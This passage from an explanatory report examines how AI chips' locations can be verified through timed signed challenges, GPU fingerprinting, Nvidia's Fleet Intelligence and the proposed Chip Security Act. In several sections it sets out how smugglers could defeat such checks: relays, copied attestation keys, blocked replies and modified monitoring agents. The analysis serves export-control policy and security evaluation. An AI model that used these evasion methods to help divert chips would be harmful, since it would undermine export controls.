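2. The chip signs the nonce with its factory identity key, or with an attestation key that the identity key certifies, as on the H100.
3. The landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives. It then verifies the signature and checks that the key belongs to the expected chip.

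Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* between the landmark and the chip can be at most:

d ≤ ½ × 200 × *t* = 100*t* km

A 10 ms round trip puts the chip within 1,000 km. Around Singapore, a circle of that size includes peninsular Malaysia but no part of mainland China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there couldn't rule out China even with a reply in 2 ms. (Microwave links carry signals through air at almost the full speed of light. A cautious verifier would therefore allow 150 km per millisecond of round trip instead of 100.)

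A slow reply proves little about a chip's location. If the chip takes 60 ms to answer a landmark in Singapore, it could be up to 6,000 km away, so it could be in Beijing or Kuala Lumpur. It could also be in the next street, if the network is congested or the operator delays every message on purpose. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence", because an operator can lengthen it but can't make a signal travel faster than light.

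Delays also make the circle larger even when the operator is honest. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), an earlier proposal for checking where websites are, cites a delay of about 5 ms at the edge of the network. The chip also needs time to sign. If signing took 30 ms and the network 5 ms, the landmark would measure 35 ms, which would show only that the chip was within 3,500 km of it. The verifier could subtract the 30 ms only if the operator couldn't make the chip sign faster.

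Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip has to be inside every circle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes converting each delay into an estimated distance and triangulating the chip's position. A hostile operator could shift that estimated position by delaying the replies to some landmarks more than others. Treating each delay only as a maximum distance is safer, because added delay then makes the area larger but can't exclude the chip's true position.

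Owners may not want to tell anyone where their chips are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a FlexHEG device that could contact the landmark, time the exchange and report only that it was in a permitted area. That would require a clock that the operator can't alter. For an ordinary rented server, the landmark should time the exchange.

### Relays, copied keys and silent chips

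A smuggler could leave a small computer at the approved site to forward each challenge to the real GPU in another country. If only the GPU has the key, every reply has to come from there, and a relay over 2,500 km of fibre adds at least 25 ms. Timing is therefore useful against the cuckoo attack. If an inspector in a Southeast Asian warehouse connected a cable to a replica and the answer came from China, the inspector would notice the extra delay, provided that genuine servers answer at a steady speed.

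If honest replies vary widely in how long they take, the delay added by a relay can go unnoticed. *5G CATS* (2026) examines a location check over 5G mobile networks, where the verifier has to set its time limit above the slowest honest reply. On an ordinary 5G connection, honest round trips range from about 27 to 57 ms, mainly because the network decides when each device may transmit. With a limit just above 57 ms, a chip that could answer in 27 ms has 30 ms to spare, enough for a relay of about 3,000 km. In simulation, a special low-delay 5G service cut the variation to 2.6 ms, which let the verifier reject every reply that came through a 300 km relay.

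Honest chips will still occasionally reply too late. If this happens to one reply in 1,000 and the verifier checks every day, a chip has about a 31 per cent chance of failing at least once in a year. Erasing a chip's key after a single failure would disable many honest owners' hardware. *5G CATS* instead proposes short "execution leases". After a failed check, the chip stops computing until it passes another one, and the verifier looks for a pattern of failures before concluding that someone is relaying the replies.

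An attacker with a copy of a GPU's key can defeat the timing check by putting the key on a laptop next to the landmark. The laptop will answer in time wherever the GPU is. The attacks on server memory took keys from processors rather than GPUs, but a copy of a GPU's key left over from the factory would work just as well. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that better physical protection of the identity key would make location checks much more trustworthy.

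The smuggler can also stop a GPU from answering, for example with a firewall. The landmark then has no reply to time, but it also gets no reply from a legitimate GPU that is under repair, in a data centre with no internet connection or in a crate in a warehouse. Suppose a manufacturer has 100,000 GPUs abroad and 2 per cent of them are switched off on any given day. Another 200 that had gone missing would be hard to notice among those 2,000. Most of the legitimate ones will come back online within weeks, so a long silence is more suspicious, but a smuggler can claim that the missing chips are spares in storage. To check that claim, someone has to visit the warehouse, open the crates and power up some of the chips.

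### Recognising a GPU without its key

Attackers with physical access might extract a GPU's key, so *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying the GPU by its hardware instead. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model, and these can affect a chip's behaviour in ways a program can measure. The paper's proof of concept recognised previously measured GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

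Alpay and Alpay developed a method that a customer can use on a rented GPU without administrator rights or any help from Nvidia. A GPU contains many small processing units, 170 of them in an RTX 5090. The customer's program has each unit read from various parts of the memory and counts the clock cycles each read takes. Units further from a given part of the memory take longer to read it, so the timings form a map of the chip. On one RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, a unit's timing typically varied by only 0.09 cycles.

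Alpay and Alpay then compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000. A classifier assigned all 358 processing units to the correct chip using only the shape of the timings. The two chips are different products with different numbers of units, which makes this result less impressive. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the method can separate two chips of the same model, and they rely on earlier research for that. The developer in the running example would need to separate chips of the same model to tell its eight H100s from any others.

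The method looks more convincing as a way to detect the wrong type of chip. On Nvidia's older V100, the program found a single memory region. It found two groups of 66 processing units on an H200 and two groups of 74 on a B200. Reads across the B200's two halves took about 30 cycles longer. These differences could expose a provider that billed for a B200 but supplied a V100.

Alpay and Alpay also tested location, and their results depended heavily on how close the landmarks were. In a first test of a machine in Sofia, 30 of 48 landmarks gave readings. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the test couldn't rule out Reykjavik. They later used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices, to locate a B200. The nearest device recorded 0.79 ms, which gives a radius of 79 km, and the combined readings put the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre. For a V100 with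 fewer landmarks nearby, the readings put it within 270 km. One of the 169 devices in the B200 test reported an impossibly short time because its registered location was wrong, so the researchers discarded it. Such errors are dangerous because they can make a distant chip look close.

The researchers argue that the timing map prevents relays because a machine elsewhere couldn't reproduce it. But in the B200 test, the landmarks timed the server's network reply, not the GPU. Measuring the whole GPU takes about 2.5 seconds, which is too long for a distance check. A dishonest provider could presumably answer the landmarks from a nearby machine and send the measuring program to a GPU on another continent. It might also record a chip's map once and replay it later. Alpay and Alpay claim the guarantee only for cooperative hosts, and consider attestation with a built-in key stronger where available.

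### Remote checks and inspections compared

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied which methods would best help enforce export controls. They judged two to be best: timed challenges over the network (which they call ping-based location verification) and physical inspections. In a cost-benefit analysis of the two, they found the timed challenges more cost-effective. Their preferred system would use timed challenges for most chips and add a small number of inspections. The study came out in September 2026, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site relaying a report by MIT Technology Review.

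Combining the two methods makes sense because they fail in different circumstances. If 200 of 10,000 servers stop answering, inspectors can visit only those 200. They can also examine chips that are offline or in storage. However, "cost-effective" here means good value for enforcing export rules across many chips, and a developer with one valuable model has more to lose from a single forged answer than a government does from one missing server.

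The network side could be fairly cheap. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. An earlier demonstration with H100s used ordinary Google Cloud servers as landmarks, so the verifier might not have to build its own.

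### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. Nvidia describes it mainly as a tool for finding GPUs that are overheating, faulty or idle, and offers it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. The customer installs an agent, a small open-source program, on each server. The agent can't change the server's settings, but it sends readings about the server, its GPUs and their connections to Nvidia's cloud service. There the customer can view the readings for each group of machines enrolled at the same site.

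The agent also collects measurements of each GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs. Nvidia's verification service checks them daily or whenever the customer asks.

Nvidia doesn't list location among the things the GPU signs, and its post about the service doesn't explain how the service locates a GPU. According to TRT World, an Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the software could estimate a GPU's location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers. If so, the estimate's security depends on whether the GPU signs the timed reply. If the agent answers the timing servers and the GPU signs only the daily measurements, an operator could run the agent in Malaysia and fetch the signed measurements from a GPU in China.

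The service supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but offers attestation only on the last two. The eight H100s in the running example are Hopper chips, so the service would collect only ordinary readings from them, which a dishonest operator could presumably fake by modifying the agent. This is a limit of the service, since H100s can sign attestation reports.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement applies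 to "some" overseas providers, and that the tool would verify their chips and locations for Commerce Department audits.

Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported a narrower rule that required Southeast Asian companies to enrol before becoming official Nvidia partners. At that point, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

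Nvidia hasn't said when the new requirement takes effect or how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. The figure of 100,000 GPUs measures how widely customers have installed the tool, not how well it detects smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" to China through 2025. That unit measures computing power, so the estimate isn't directly comparable with the 100,000 figure, but smuggled chips are the least likely to run Nvidia's agent.

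### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported.

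On 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that his was the last approval needed from congressional leaders and that the text had changed very little. As of early December, Congress had not passed the bill, so the Act was not yet law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act's chances are fairly good.

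The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for tracking the location of advanced chips sent abroad or monitoring inventory. It doesn't prescribe timed challenges. Infobae reports that inspections and sworn statements from companies would also be acceptable, and CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, presents on-site audits as the solution for data centres without an internet connection. But a buyer like the one in the alleged Super Micro diversion would probably also sign a false statement about location.

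*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the draft also didn't specify how to verify a location after someone has compromised a trusted execution environment, or what should happen to users who fake the readings. The first gap became more pressing after researchers extracted attestation keys from working servers.

China's internet regulator objected to location tracking long before the bill neared passage. In August 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quoted a report that the regulator had met Nvidia over "serious security issues". The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

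| Party | Main argument | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The Act's sponsors | The technology already exists, and smuggling threatens national security | Existing chips can prove their identity, but nobody has shown that a large system would withstand determined smugglers |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | The requirements are new, untested and possibly unworkable, so the government should study feasibility and cost first | Nvidia is already using a similar tool for export compliance |
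| Nvidia | Diversion is negligible beside the computing power China already has, and backdoors or "kill switches" would be bad for GPUs and for customers' trust | Timed challenges need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, and prosecutors allege diversion worth billions |
| China's cyberspace regulator | Location tracking and remote shutdown make the chips a security risk | The Act requires a location check, not a way to disable chips |

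In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion, but *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China. Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors in the House, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet its requirements, but that the company never put this in writing. Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

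The industry's strongest argument is that Fleet Intelligence needs testing. It may work well for customers who want to locate their own GPUs, but locating GPUs that someone is trying to hide is much harder. Congress can't know how well the system works until outsiders have tried to fool it with relays and modified agents. That is a good reason to test it before relying on it, but it hardly justifies doing nothing, since inspections based on serial-number stickers have allegedly failed already.

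The Act doesn't require remote shutdown, but the Chinese regulator's worry about it has some basis. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 under which each advanced processor would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. The execution leases in *5G CATS* would also stop a chip that failed its location checks. A foreign buyer could reasonably fear that a location requirement will later become a way to switch its hardware off.

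### What location adds for the developer

The developer could check the location without waiting for Congress or Nvidia by renting a small server near the data centre from a different company and using it as a landmark. If each of the eight listed GPUs returned a signed answer within 3 ms, all eight would be within 300 km of the server, assuming that nobody had copied their keys. In a large country, that could be enough to show which courts and police have authority over them. The developer can already get the GPUs' signatures through its own software in the confidential virtual machine, but it would have to measure how long genuine H100s take to sign. If signing takes much longer than the messages take to travel, the result may be too imprecise to be useful.

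The developer should repeat the check, because the operator could move the server the next day. It should also run the timing test on the key that will receive the weights. Otherwise the operator could let the listed GPUs answer from the right building while connecting the developer to a server somewhere else. Even a perfect result wouldn't show which building the server is in or who can open its case. It also wouldn't protect the weights from an operator in the right country who wants to copy them.

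A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. Suppose a Chinese company rents GPUs in Malaysia and logs in from Shanghai. The GPUs are where they should be, so they answer every challenge on time, and their signatures don't depend on whose programs they are running. The distance hardly affects the customer either, since an extra 50 ms for commands to arrive doesn't noticeably slow a training run that lasts for weeks.

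IAPS therefore treats checks on a chip's location, its user and its use as three separate tasks. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The export-licence rules of November 2026 address this by restricting who may buy chips for data centres in those countries. Finding out who rents the chips requires checking the cloud provider's customers, and a customer who signs up through a shell company can deceive the provider much as the alleged smugglers deceived inspectors.
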